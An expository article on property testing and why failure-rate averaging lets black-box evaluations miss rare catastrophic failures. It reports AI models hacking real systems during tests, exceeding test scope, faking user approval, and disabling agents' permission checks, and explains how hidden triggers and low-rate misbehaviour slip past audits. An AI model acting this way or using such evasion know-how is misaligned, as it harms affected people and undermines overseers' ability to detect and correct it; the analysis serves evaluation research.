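# Rare catastrophic failures and the averaging distance measures of property testing

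## What a property tester promises and how it measures distance

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science. It studies randomized procedures that examine a small part of a very large object and decide whether the object has some property or differs substantially from every object that has it. The object may be a graph, a list of numbers, an image, or a function, such as one computed by a program or a trained neural network. Many of these procedures examine an amount that does not grow with the size of the object. The tradeoff is that they answer only an approximate question, so an object that almost has the property may pass.

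What counts as "almost" depends on how one measures distance, and the usual measure is an average over all inputs. This is harmless for many applications, but it is a problem when the property is the absence of some catastrophic failure, because by this measure a system that fails on one input in a million is only a millionth away from a system that never fails.

Property testing grew out of work on checking programs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, considered a user who has an extremely fast program for some function but can run it only as a black box. They gave methods for estimating how often the program errs on a random input, and for computing the right answer on any particular input provided that the program is "not too faulty on average", so the field measured error by averaging from the start. Rubinfeld and Sudan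 (1996), in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing*, developed a general notion of testing from these methods. They looked for local conditions, each involving a few inputs, such that any function far from the property violates a substantial fraction of them. A tester can then check a few of these conditions at random. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, began the systematic theory, extended it from algebra to graphs and connected it to the theory of machine learning. The basic definition has barely changed since, and Ron (2025), in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant*, still starts from it.

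### The definition

Let f be the function that the tested system computes, which assigns one fixed output to each of N possible inputs. A property is a set of functions that count as acceptable, such as the functions that never produce a catastrophic output or the polynomials of degree at most 3. A query is one evaluation of f on an input that the tester chooses or draws at random. A tester's efficiency is measured by the number of queries it makes.

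The Hamming distance between two functions f and g is the fraction of inputs on which they differ:

δ(f, g) = (number of inputs x with f(x) ≠ g(x)) / N

This is also the probability that f and g disagree on an input drawn uniformly at random. Every input has the same weight. So does every disagreement, since δ records that two outputs differ and ignores by how much. The distance from f to a property is its distance to the nearest function in the property, and f is ε-far from the property if that distance is at least ε. In other words, one would have to change the outputs on at least a fraction ε of all inputs to make f acceptable. (Authors differ on whether a distance of exactly ε counts as far, which makes no practical difference.)

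A tester, as Goldreich (2016) defines it in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, is a randomized algorithm that receives ε, may query f, and meets two conditions for every f:

- If f has the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If f is ε-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The probability depends only on the tester's own random choices. The guarantee assumes nothing about what functions are typical, so it covers a system that an adversary built as well as one that went wrong by accident, provided the adversary could not predict those choices. The figure 2/3 is a convention, because running the tester t times and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of error shrink exponentially in t.

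A tester has one-sided error if it always accepts functions that have the property, so a rejection proves that the function lacks it. A tester with two-sided error may occasionally reject a function that has the property. A tester is adaptive if it chooses later queries based on earlier answers, and non-adaptive if it fixes all its queries in advance.

The definition doesn't constrain the tester on functions that lack the property but lie less than ε away from it, and Goldreich and colleagues state explicitly that the tester may behave arbitrarily there. In an example from Ron, the tester checks whether a list of n distinct numbers is sorted. It picks about 2/ε random positions, looks up each value found there by binary search, and rejects if any search ends at the wrong place. The list 1, 2, …, n/2 − 1, n, n/2, …, n − 1 could be sorted by changing a single entry, so its distance from sorted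 is 1/n. Yet half of all the searches fail, because the misplaced n is in the middle, where every search begins. The tester will almost certainly reject this list, but it will almost certainly accept one whose only wrong entry is at a position that no other search passes through.

A tester is therefore not guaranteed to catch small deviations, and a large class of testers will usually miss them. Ron observes that a tester whose queries are each uniformly distributed must tolerate small deviations. Suppose f differs from some acceptable function g on a fraction δ of inputs, and the tester makes q queries. The chance that any query lands on a point of difference is at most qδ. If none does, the tester sees what it would have seen when testing g, which it must accept with probability at least 2/3. So when δ is well below 1/q, the tester accepts f with nearly the same probability as g. Most of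 the literature treats this as a benefit, because it makes the tester robust to noise, but it is a problem when the deviations are rare catastrophic failures.

### Why the distance is an average

The gap between "has the property" and "ε-far" exists because an exact decision can require reading the whole input. Take the set of n-bit strings with an even number of 1s. Flipping any one bit moves a string into or out of the set, so an exact decision requires reading all n bits. But every string is at most one flip away from the set, so no string is ε-far for any ε above 1/n. A procedure that accepts everything without reading any bits is therefore a correct tester. Goldreich and colleagues note that always accepting also works for several graph properties, including connectivity in their model.

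The majority property, which holds when a string of n bits contains more 1s than 0s, is a less degenerate case. A string with a bare majority and one that just misses it can differ in a single position. Goldreich proves that an algorithm making q queries can tell random strings of these two kinds apart with an advantage of at most q/n, because they look the same until it reads the position where they differ. Deciding the property exactly therefore takes a number of queries proportional to n. If the algorithm has to reject only strings that are ε-far from having a majority, it can estimate the share of 1s well enough from a random sample of about 1/ε² bits, so the number of queries doesn't depend on n.

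The property "never fails" behaves the same way. If a system with N inputs fails on a single unknown input, q queries find it with probability q/N. For 100-bit inputs, N is about 1.3 × 10^30, and a tester making a billion queries a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. When distance is averaged over inputs, the tester is not required to detect this case. It only has to detect systems that fail on at least a fraction ε of inputs, where each random query has at least an ε chance of finding a failure, however large N is.

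The tester's guarantee also depends on randomness. An evaluator that chooses test inputs from a fixed list, or by any other deterministic rule, always checks the same inputs when it finds no failures, and it must then accept. A system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and fails on all the others will therefore pass. To reject every ε-far system, a deterministic evaluator would have to check at least a fraction 1 − ε of all inputs. Goldreich makes the corresponding argument for majority, where a deterministic tester needs at least n/2 queries.

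Goldreich lists several circumstances in which an approximate answer is worth having. Objects close to the property may be good enough, or easy to repair. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a design represented as a graph, where the number of edges to change measures how much work it takes to correct the design. It may be known beforehand that every object is either perfect or very bad. The tester may serve as a quick screen before an exact check, or the object may be so large that there is no alternative. A system with a rare catastrophic failure fits only the last of these descriptions. It is neither perfect nor far from perfect, no exact check follows the test, and an easy repair doesn't help someone who doesn't know that anything needs repairing.

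The averaged distance is not the only possible one. Goldreich points out that distance depends on how objects are represented. In a deliberately contrived example, every object is rewritten in an error-correcting code, a redundant encoding that makes any two different objects differ in a constant fraction of positions. No two different objects are then close, so approximate decision becomes exact decision. However, the tester would need to query the encoded version. An evaluator who can only run a system on inputs and read its answers has no encoded version to query, and would have to evaluate the system on every input to produce one.

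### The simplest tester

For the property "never produces a catastrophic output", the nearest acceptable function to f is f with a harmless output substituted wherever it fails. The distance from f to the property is therefore the number of failing inputs divided by N, which is the failure rate under the uniform distribution. We can simplify the problem by replacing each output with a label, 1 for catastrophic and 0 for clean, and asking whether the resulting function is 0 everywhere. A judge, which is a person or program that looks at the output, assigns the label. We assume the judge recognises every failure, and all the difficulties described below remain even then.

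The obvious tester draws s inputs independently and uniformly at random, runs the system on each, rejects if the judge finds a failure, and otherwise accepts. The opening example in Raskhodnikova's *Property Testing Tutorial* uses this tester to decide whether a long string consists only of 0s. The tester has one-sided error because it always accepts a system that never fails, and each rejection comes with a failing input that anyone can check.

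How large must s be? If the system is ε-far from the property, each draw misses the failure set with probability at most 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so

Pr[all s draws miss] ≤ (1 − ε)^s ≤ e^(−εs).

To bring this down to an accepted chance β of missing an ε-far system, it is enough to take

s = ln(1/β) / ε.

With ε = 1% and β = 5%, ln 20 is about 3.0, so s is about 300 queries. Raskhodnikova takes s = 2/ε, or 200 queries at the same ε, which leaves a chance of missing of about 13.5%, well below the conventional bound of 1/3. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so 300 queries are enough whether a system has a thousand possible inputs or 2^100.

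Choosing the inputs adaptively would not improve on this much. As long as every label comes back clean, an adaptive tester's queries follow a list that it could have written down beforehand, once its random choices are fixed. Raskhodnikova uses this observation in her proof that about 1/ε queries are unavoidable. The observation holds for a tester that sees only the judge's labels. If the system's ordinary outputs gave hints about where it fails, an adaptive tester could use them to choose its next inputs.

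### A system that passes

Suppose a system takes 100-bit inputs and fails catastrophically exactly when 20 particular bits are all 1. On every other input, it behaves correctly and shows no sign of the trigger. The evaluator does not know that the trigger exists or which bits it uses.

The other 80 bits are free, so the system fails on 2^80 inputs, which is more than 10^24. This is 2^−20 of the 2^100 possible inputs, or about one in a million. That fraction is the system's Hamming distance from a system that never fails. It is about ten thousand times smaller than the 1% that the 300-query test is tuned to.

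The test finds the failure with probability 1 − (1 − 2^−20)^300, which is about 0.0003. An evaluator who repeated the whole test every day with fresh random inputs would wait more than nine years, on average, for the first rejection. The tester is still working correctly, because the definition imposes no condition on its answer for this system. The argument about uniform queries shows that it must accept the system almost every time. An evaluator who knew beforehand that the system failed on fewer than 1% of inputs could have skipped the 300 queries, because the definition also allows a tester to accept every such system without examining it.

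Querying the all-ones input would expose this particular system, but only because its trigger consists of 1s. If the system instead failed when the same 20 bits held some arbitrary mixture of 0s and 1s, the failure rate would be identical and the all-ones input would not trigger the failure.

The weakness extends beyond the 300-query procedure. In *Relative-error monotonicity testing*, Chen, De and colleagues (2024) note that any yes/no function that outputs "yes" on very few inputs is close, in Hamming distance, to the function that outputs "no" everywhere. If "yes" means that a system fails on that input, then every system with rare failures counts as nearly perfect, whatever triggers the failures and whatever their consequences.

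### A rigid property does not help

"Never fails" constrains a function only loosely, since a correct output on one input implies nothing about the output on any other. A tester might do better with a property that requires the function's values to fit together, because a wrong value should then conflict with related values.

Linearity is the standard example, and the field began with it. A function f from n-bit strings to single bits is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, where + adds bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Such a function returns the parity of some fixed subset of its input bits. Its values on the n strings that contain a single 1 determine all its other values, and any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. The test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld draws x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x + y, and rejects if f(x + y) ≠ f(x) + f(y). Lecture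 notes on MIT OpenCourseWare contain a proof that a single round rejects a function at distance δ from linear with probability at least 2δ/9, and mention that Fourier analysis raises the bound to δ. With the better bound, 300 rounds (900 queries) are enough to reject a function that is 1%-far from linear with probability at least 95%.

If the value of a linear function on 100-bit inputs is flipped at one input z, the function is no longer linear, and its distance from linear is 2^−100. This is the smallest distance a nonlinear function can have, because two different functions must differ on at least one input. A round of the test can detect the change only if x, y or x + y equals z. Each of the three is uniformly distributed, so the probability is at most 3 × 2^−100, or about 2 in 10^30. If the value at z causes the catastrophe, the 900 queries will almost certainly not find it.

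Rigidity does make it possible to recognise the wrong value once somebody asks for it. The value at z should equal f(x) + f(x + z) for any x, but on the corrupted function this fails for nearly every x. A user who already has z can therefore detect the error with two more queries and even recover the correct answer, which is useful when testing cannot rule failures out. A tester does not have z and must find it among 2^100 inputs, and the other values, all of them correct, contain no information about where it is.

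## From a safety requirement to a failure rate and a number of queries

Safety requirements usually limit the number of catastrophes over some amount of use, say at most k in M uses, rather than specifying a distance ε. A system that fails on each use with probability p produces pM catastrophes on average. The requirement therefore allows a failure rate of k/M, and the evaluator should set ε to that value instead of a conventional figure such as 1%. By the formula for the simplest tester, ruling out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, meaning at most a 5% chance of missing it, takes about 3/p queries without a failure. With p = k/M, that is about 3M/k queries.

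The system that fails when 20 particular bits of its 100-bit input are all 1 has a failure rate of 2^−20. If it receives 100 million uniformly random inputs a day, it fails about 95 times daily. Excluding a rate of 2^−20 takes about 3.1 million queries without a failure, which is as many inputs as the system receives in 45 minutes. If the requirement is instead at most one catastrophe a year at the same volume, the tolerated rate is one in 36.5 billion, and the test needs about 109 billion queries, or three years' worth of traffic. At any volume, excluding more than one expected failure over a system's lifetime takes three times as many tests as the system will have uses, because 3M/k is 3M when k = 1.

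A tolerated failure rate limits only the average number of failures, and a safety requirement may be stricter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful output with probability one in a million. The model averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, not 100% as the paper's approximation implies. If the requirement is a 95% probability of no catastrophe in M uses, the tolerated rate drops to about 0.051/M, and the test needs about 58 times M queries.

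The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and found the same three, a fourth it had already identified, and nothing else as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, mostly because their denominators count different sets of transcripts.

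The formula also works in reverse: n clean queries exclude failure rates above 3/n. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that it monitored its internal coding agents for five months and that tens of millions of sessions produced no real alert at the highest severity. If we count only ten million sessions and assume that the monitor missed no such events, their rate in that period was below 3 in 10 million. A monitor that catches only a fraction c of them gives a bound of 3/(cn), so catching one in ten raises the bound to 3 in a million.

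### Why about 1/p queries are unavoidable

An evaluator with black-box access, who sees only the system's answers, cannot do much better than 3/p queries without information about where the failures lie. To prove this, suppose that the evaluator makes at most q queries, accepts g, a system that never fails, with probability at least 1 − α, and rejects each system with failure rate p with probability at least 1 − β. Choose a set F at random from all sets that contain a fraction p of the inputs, and build a system that fails on F and answers as g does on all other inputs.

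1. Once the evaluator's random choices are fixed, its queries to g form a definite list x₁, …, x_q, even if it is adaptive.
2. When it tests the failing system, it receives the same answers, and so makes the same queries, until one of them lands in F.
3. Each input on the list lies in F with probability p, so the chance that any of them does is at most qp.
4. If none does, the evaluator gives the same verdict as it gave for g.

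The probability of rejecting the failing system therefore exceeds the probability of rejecting g by at most qp. This gives 1 − β ≤ α + qp, or

q ≥ (1 − α − β) / p.

With a 5% error rate in each direction, the evaluator needs at least 0.9/p queries. If it never rejects a safe system, it must accept whenever all q of its queries miss F. When the number of possible inputs is huge, this happens with probability very close to (1 − p)^q, or higher if it repeats queries. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3/p queries, the same as plain random sampling.

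The bound holds even when the trigger is very simple. This matters because most sets of 2^80 inputs have no description short enough to fit inside a real program, so the proof might seem to apply only to imaginary systems. Suppose the evaluator knows that the system fails on some pattern of values in 20 of its 100 input bits, but doesn't know the positions or the values. For any 20 positions, a query matches exactly one of the 2^20 possible patterns. If the positions and values are random, each query triggers the failure with probability 2^−20, and the proof works as before. The evaluator still needs about a million queries to catch the failure 95% of the time. Knowing the positions would not help much, because there would still be 2^20 patterns to try.

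Choosing queries adaptively helps once the evaluator has found a failing input, although finding that input takes most of the queries. The evaluator can then flip each of the input's 100 bits in turn. The failure disappears exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the trigger, so 100 more queries reveal the whole trigger.

### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

The calculations so far assume that inputs have the same distribution in testing and in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model whose trigger is rare among the test inputs but common after release. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then driven in a snowy region.

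In Srivastava's setup, the model computes a hidden yes/no variable from each input, and this variable decides whether it behaves safely. The trigger occurs with probability at most p_test on the evaluator's inputs and at least p_use in deployment. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss on triggered inputs and on others. A passive evaluator draws m independent test inputs, looks at the outputs, and estimates the model's average loss in deployment. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, there is a model, either the safe one or the triggered one, on which the expected error is at least

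(p_use × L / 4) × (1 − p_test)^m.

The two models can give different answers only on triggered inputs, and all m draws miss the trigger with probability at least (1 − p_test)^m. When that happens, the evaluator sees the same answers from both models, but their deployment losses differ by at least p_use × L, so no single estimate can be close to both losses.

For example, suppose the trigger occurs once in a million test inputs and once in ten real ones, L = 1, and the evaluator makes 100,000 queries. There is about a 90% chance that the trigger never occurs in the test. The two models' losses differ by 10 percentage points, and the evaluator's expected error on at least one of them is 2.3 points or more.

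The theorem assumes that the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one whenever the trigger is absent, so ordinary answers contain no hint of the difference. It also assumes that the evaluator cannot draw inputs from the deployment distribution. A further assumption, that one triggered output is enough to tell the models apart, only makes the evaluator's task easier. Srivastava notes that the construction is a worst case and doesn't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. In the snow example, the evaluator could test in snow, but would have to know that snow matters.

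Srivastava handles evaluators who choose their own inputs by placing the trigger set with a random hash function, a compact formula that spreads the set so evenly that every new query hits it with the same probability p. The bound on the error is then (p × L / 4) × (1 − mp). It uses p instead of the passive bound's p_use because a randomly placed set covers, on average, the same fraction of any distribution of inputs. A random trigger therefore can't be expected to be rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava uses cryptography to create that gap against an adaptive evaluator. Whoever supplies the deployment inputs holds a secret key for making triggers, and an evaluator who has neither the key nor any way to compute the function behind the trigger cannot find one in feasible time.

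When the test inputs are independent draws, his figures agree with the 3/p rule. At a trigger rate of one in a thousand, the first hit takes 1,000 queries on average, 2,996 queries give a 95% chance of at least one, and 4,606 give 99%. (His theorem says that these numbers are required, but the proof shows only that they suffice. The exact minimum for 95% is 2,995.)

### Accepting a system that sometimes fails

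A requirement of at most k catastrophes allows some failures, but the simplest tester rejects a system after a single failure. If the test is sized to exclude a failure rate of p, it rejects a system whose true rate is p/2 about 78% of the time, even though that system meets the requirement. At p/10 it still rejects about 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate of about p/58. A longer test makes this worse, because any system with a nonzero failure rate will eventually fail if it is tested for long enough.

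Tolerant testing deals with this problem by giving the tester two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. With high probability, the tester must accept any object within distance ε₁ of the property and reject any object farther than ε₂ from it. Ron credits the first explicit definition to Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, and explains that tolerant testing is essentially equivalent to estimating the distance. The tester can use an estimate accurate to within half the gap between the thresholds to decide whether to accept or reject. Conversely, a series of tolerant tests can narrow down the distance, with each test removing a third of the remaining range.

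Ron describes properties of strings for which a standard tester needs a number of queries that depends only on ε, while a tolerant tester must read almost the whole string. The property "never fails" is easier to test tolerantly, because the distance is the failure rate, which the evaluator can estimate by counting failures. The number of queries needed depends on how close together the two thresholds are.

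Suppose that the evaluator wants to accept systems that fail at most once per million uses and reject those that fail at least twice per million, with a 5% chance of error each way. In n queries, a system with failure rate r produces nr failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(nr). In a normal distribution, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The cutoff should therefore sit 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for the lower rate r₁ and 1.645 below the mean for the higher rate r₂. Solving for n gives

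n = (1.645 / (√r₂ − √r₁))².

For failure rates of one and two per million, this is about 15.8 million queries. The exact calculation, using the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events, gives 15.7 million. The evaluator expects about 16 failures from the acceptable system and 31 from the unacceptable one, and rejects a system if it sees 23 or more. The table compares this with other pairs of thresholds, again with errors of at most 5%. The last row uses the normal approximation.

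| Accept at or below (per million) | Reject at or above (per million) | Queries | Reject on seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 million | 1 failure |
| 1 | 10 | 630,000 | 3 failures |
| 1 | 2 | 15.7 million | 23 failures |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 billion | about 1,190 failures |

Testing for two failures per million therefore takes about ten times as many queries if the test must tolerate one failure per million instead of none. Tolerance adds few queries if the evaluator can accept a wide gap between the thresholds.

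The same arithmetic limits comparisons between systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports attacks that hide malicious instructions in what a model sees while operating a computer. With extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against an earlier model, Opus 5. The company says the difference is indistinguishable from noise. If both models had the same true rate and the attempts were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. But the attempts were probably not independent, because they came from 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, and all five successes against Opus 5 came from a single scenario.

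### Failures that depend on the input and failures that happen by chance

So far, the system has given one fixed output for each input. But language models usually choose each word at random from a distribution they compute, so the same request can receive harmless answers a thousand times and then a harmful one. Let r(x) be the probability that a single run on input x fails. The failure rate p is the average of r(x) over the inputs. A system that always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest has the same p as a system that fails with probability one in a million on every input.

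If the evaluator draws a fresh random input for every query, it cannot tell the two systems apart, and the 3/p rule applies to both. If it runs one input repeatedly, it learns much about the second system but almost nothing about the first. For a fixed number of runs, repeating inputs never improves the chance of seeing at least one failure. The probability that m runs on one random input produce no failures is the average of (1 − r(x))^m, which is at least (1 − p)^m, the probability for m fresh inputs.

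Repeated runs instead measure how likely the system is to fail on a particular request if many people send it or one person keeps trying. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the challenge only once would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such actions.

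Angell and colleagues measured this effect on a larger scale. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One request was for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They gave the requests to five fairly small language models that had undergone safety training, without adding any of the manipulative prompts known as jailbreaks. For each request, they first generated one answer from each model by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word. They then generated 10,000 random answers to each request, over three million per model. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

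| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to only one of the 313 requests, but with repeated sampling it gave at least one harmful answer to more than a sixth of them. The models' ranking can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with fewer samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples per request.

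These percentages count requests with at least one harmful answer, so they don't give the models' average failure rates. A request counts the same whether one answer in 10,000 is harmful or half of them are. A request with no harmful answers may still be unsafe, since 10,000 clean runs exclude only rates above about 3 in 10,000 for that request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of perfectly safe requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms on its answers were rarer than this, but a judge's error rate can vary from model to model.

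The chance of failure can also depend on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the new failure probabilities with a method that samples from a deliberately unsafe version of each model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after rewording. An evaluator who ran the original wording 10,000 times would most likely have seen no failure, and would have learned little about the failure rate under other wordings.

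Developers now publish rates for rare misbehaviour in actual use. Anthropic reports that, in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored in its internal traffic, Claude Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions to complete a user's task. In one case, the model passed a check that required the user's approval by quoting words the user had never written. Some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as planning to launch further agents with their permission checks turned off, occurred in less than 0.001% of completions. In a service handling 100 million completions a day, these limits would still allow up to 10,000 and 1,000 events a day, respectively.

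Anthropic's automated audit before release consists of about 4,100 sessions per model, in which another model probes for bad behaviour. If each session were a single random use, a behaviour with a rate of 0.01% would have about a 34% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a rate of 0.001% about a 4% chance. The real odds may be better, because a session can contain dozens of conversations and many of the scenarios are designed to provoke failures. A model could in principle evade the audit by deliberately misbehaving at a very low rate, although none of the models Anthropic tested managed to act at a prescribed low rate unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for producing it. Even so, the company says that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and it regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural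 evaluations.

The 1/p bound applies to an evaluator who sees only the system's answers and has no information about where the failures are. What extra information or access would let the evaluator use fewer queries?

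## Counting failures under the inputs that will actually occur

One useful form of extra access is a supply of real requests. Uniform counting gives every possible input the same weight, but the inputs that a system receives in use are a small and very uneven selection. Let D be the distribution of inputs in real use. The distance between two functions can then be the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from D:

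dist_D(f, g) = Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn from D

The Hamming distance is the special case in which D is uniform. When D is the distribution of inputs in real use, the distance from f to the property "never fails" is the failure rate in real use.

The system that fails when 20 particular bits of its 100-bit input are all 1 fails on one possible input in a million. But if those bits record settings that 1% of real requests happen to combine, its distance from a system that never fails is 1% when measured over real requests. A sample of 300 real requests then has a 95% chance of exposing the failure, compared with 0.03% for 300 uniform inputs. The evaluator doesn't have to know the trigger or be able to describe D.

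The new measure can also miss failures. If no real request contains the trigger, the system is at distance zero from the property, and sampling from D will never find any of its 2^80 failing inputs. D also weights inputs only by how often they occur, regardless of how much harm a failure would do.

Before release there is no real use to sample, so an evaluator may have to use requests sent to an earlier version, and the result then applies to those requests. The calculation also assumes independent draws. Three hundred requests from one afternoon's log may come from a handful of users, in which case they provide less information than three hundred independent requests would.

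### The distribution-free model

Goldreich and colleagues introduced distribution-free testing in the same paper that began the systematic theory. In the version given by Chen and Xie (2015), in *Tight Bounds for the Distribution-Free Testing of Monotone Conjunctions*, both f and D are unknown, and the tester has two kinds of access:

- It can query f on any input z of its choice and receive f(z).
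- It can ask for a sample, and receives an input z drawn independently from D together with f(z).

The tester must meet the same two conditions as before, now for every f and every D, with distance measured under D. Samples and queries both count towards the tester's complexity, since each requires running the system once.

Allowing any distribution D does not increase the number of samples needed to test "never fails". The simplest tester's formula relied only on each draw having at least an ε chance of landing in the failure set, which is true for draws from D by the definition of the distance. The lower bound of about 1/ε also still holds, because D might be uniform. The tester does not need to find out what D is, which matters because even checking whether D is uniform over n-bit strings takes a number of samples exponential in n, as Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) point out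 in *Testable Testing*.

Under this definition, a function has the property only if it is acceptable on all inputs, including those that never occur, while the distance counts only inputs that D can produce. A function can therefore be at distance zero without having the property, and the tester may then accept or reject it. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) considers the property that f outputs 1 on at most a fifth of its N inputs. A tester can ignore D and estimate the share of 1s from about 1/ε² uniform queries, because any function that is ε-far under some D must exceed a fifth by a noticeable margin. But a tester that must also accept every function at distance zero under D needs at least about N/log N queries. An evaluator who wants to excuse failures on inputs that never occur needs a tester that meets this stricter requirement.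 For the property "never fails", the requirement adds no difficulty, because a tester that only samples from D never sees those inputs.

### Violations that involve several inputs

A single failing input proves that a system violates "never fails", but other requirements relate a system's answers on different inputs. For example, suppose a filter reads n warning signs, each present (1) or absent (0), and outputs 1 to block a request. If it blocks a request, it should still block it when more warning signs are present. In other words, the filter should compute a monotone function f, meaning that changing input bits from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. It takes two inputs to show a violation, x and y, where y has all the 1s of x and more, but f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0.

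A tester with one-sided error can reject only after it has seen every input in some violation. Fei (2026) uses this in *Testing Properties of Edge Distributions* to bound the number of samples. If there are N inputs and each minimal violation consists of k of them, about N^((k−1)/k)/ε samples from D are enough to see a complete violation. This gives 1/ε for "never fails", where k = 1, and √N/ε for monotonicity, where k = 2. The square root comes from the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. With 100-bit inputs, √N is still about 10^15. The formula is only an upper bound, and for some graph properties Fei finds testers that need far fewer samples.

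If a tester knows which inputs to query, it doesn't have to wait for two conflicting inputs to appear by chance. Suppose a loan-screening system must give the same answer to two applications that differ only in one bit, such as the applicant's sex. The tester can draw an application from D, flip that bit and query the system on the altered application. If the system is ε-far from this requirement under D, each draw belongs to a violating pair with probability at least 2ε, so about 1.5/ε draws, each with one extra query, find a violation 95% of the time.

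In monotonicity testing, the tester can't determine in advance which partner to try. Halevy and Kushilevitz (2005) proved in *A Lower Bound for Distribution-Free Monotonicity Testing* that it needs at least 2^(cn) queries, for some constant c > 0. The following construction conveys the idea, though a full proof has to handle every strategy for choosing queries.

1. Choose M pairs of inputs, x_i and y_i, where y_i has all the 1s of x_i and many more. Let f(x_i) = 1 and f(y_i) = 0, and let D be uniform over these 2M inputs.
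2. Any monotone function must disagree with f on at least one member of each pair, so f is at distance at least 1/2 from monotone under D.
3. A tester that has drawn x_i could look for the violation among the inputs above it, but there are exponentially many, and f can equal 1 on nearly all of them.
4. The tester must therefore wait until it has drawn both members of some pair, which takes about √M samples. Before then, its samples look like those from a D that contains only one member of each pair, where a monotone function could have produced the same answers.
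5. There is room among the n-bit strings for exponentially many pairs that are too far apart to interfere with one another, so √M is exponential in n as well.

Under the uniform distribution, these pairs would make up a negligible share of the inputs, and the tester could ignore them. A function that is far from monotone in Hamming distance must have many violations between inputs that differ in one bit, so checking random pairs of neighbours will find one. Better methods need only about √n queries.

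Conjunctions are an intermediate case. A conjunction outputs 1 exactly when every bit in some fixed set is 1, like a system that grants access only when every check passes. Glasner and Servedio (2009), in *Distribution-Free Testing Lower Bounds for Basic Boolean Functions*, build hard cases from triples of strings. Strings a and b have their 0s in different places, and c is 0 exactly where a or b is 0. A conjunction that outputs 1 on both a and b cannot depend on any bit that is 0 in either, so it must also output 1 on c. Their function outputs 1 on a and b but 0 on c. If D is uniform over many such triples, every conjunction is wrong on at least a third of D, yet a tester that has drawn only one string from each triple has no evidence that the function isn't a conjunction.

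With m triples, it takes about √m samples to draw two strings from the same triple. Glasner and Servedio kept their triples disjoint, which limited how many fit into n bits, and obtained a lower bound of about n^(1/5). Chen and Xie let the triples overlap, fit in about n^(2/3) of them, and raised the bound to about n^(1/3). They also gave a tester that matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is fixed.

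Under the uniform distribution, testing for a conjunction takes only about 1/ε queries, because the tester can disregard 1s that are rare enough. A conjunction of k bits outputs 1 on a fraction 2^−k of inputs, so when k exceeds log₂(1/ε), it is within ε of the function that always outputs 0, and the tester can treat it as that function. Testing under an unknown distribution D takes more queries, partly because the tester has to make distinctions that the uniform tester can ignore.

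Some properties can still be tested with few queries because the function's other values determine what its value at a sampled input should be. Suppose the linear function on 100-bit inputs has one corrupted value, at z, and z makes up 1% of real requests. The tester first makes the 900 uniform queries of the linearity test, which check that f is close to some linear function. It then draws 300 inputs from D and, for each input w, picks a random x and checks whether f(w) = f(x) + f(x + w). This adds 300 samples and 600 queries, for a total of 1,800 runs, and the test catches the corruption with about 95% probability. According to Glasner and Servedio, low-degree polynomials and juntas (functions that depend on only a few of their input bits) can also be tested with essentially the same number of queries as under the uniform distribution.

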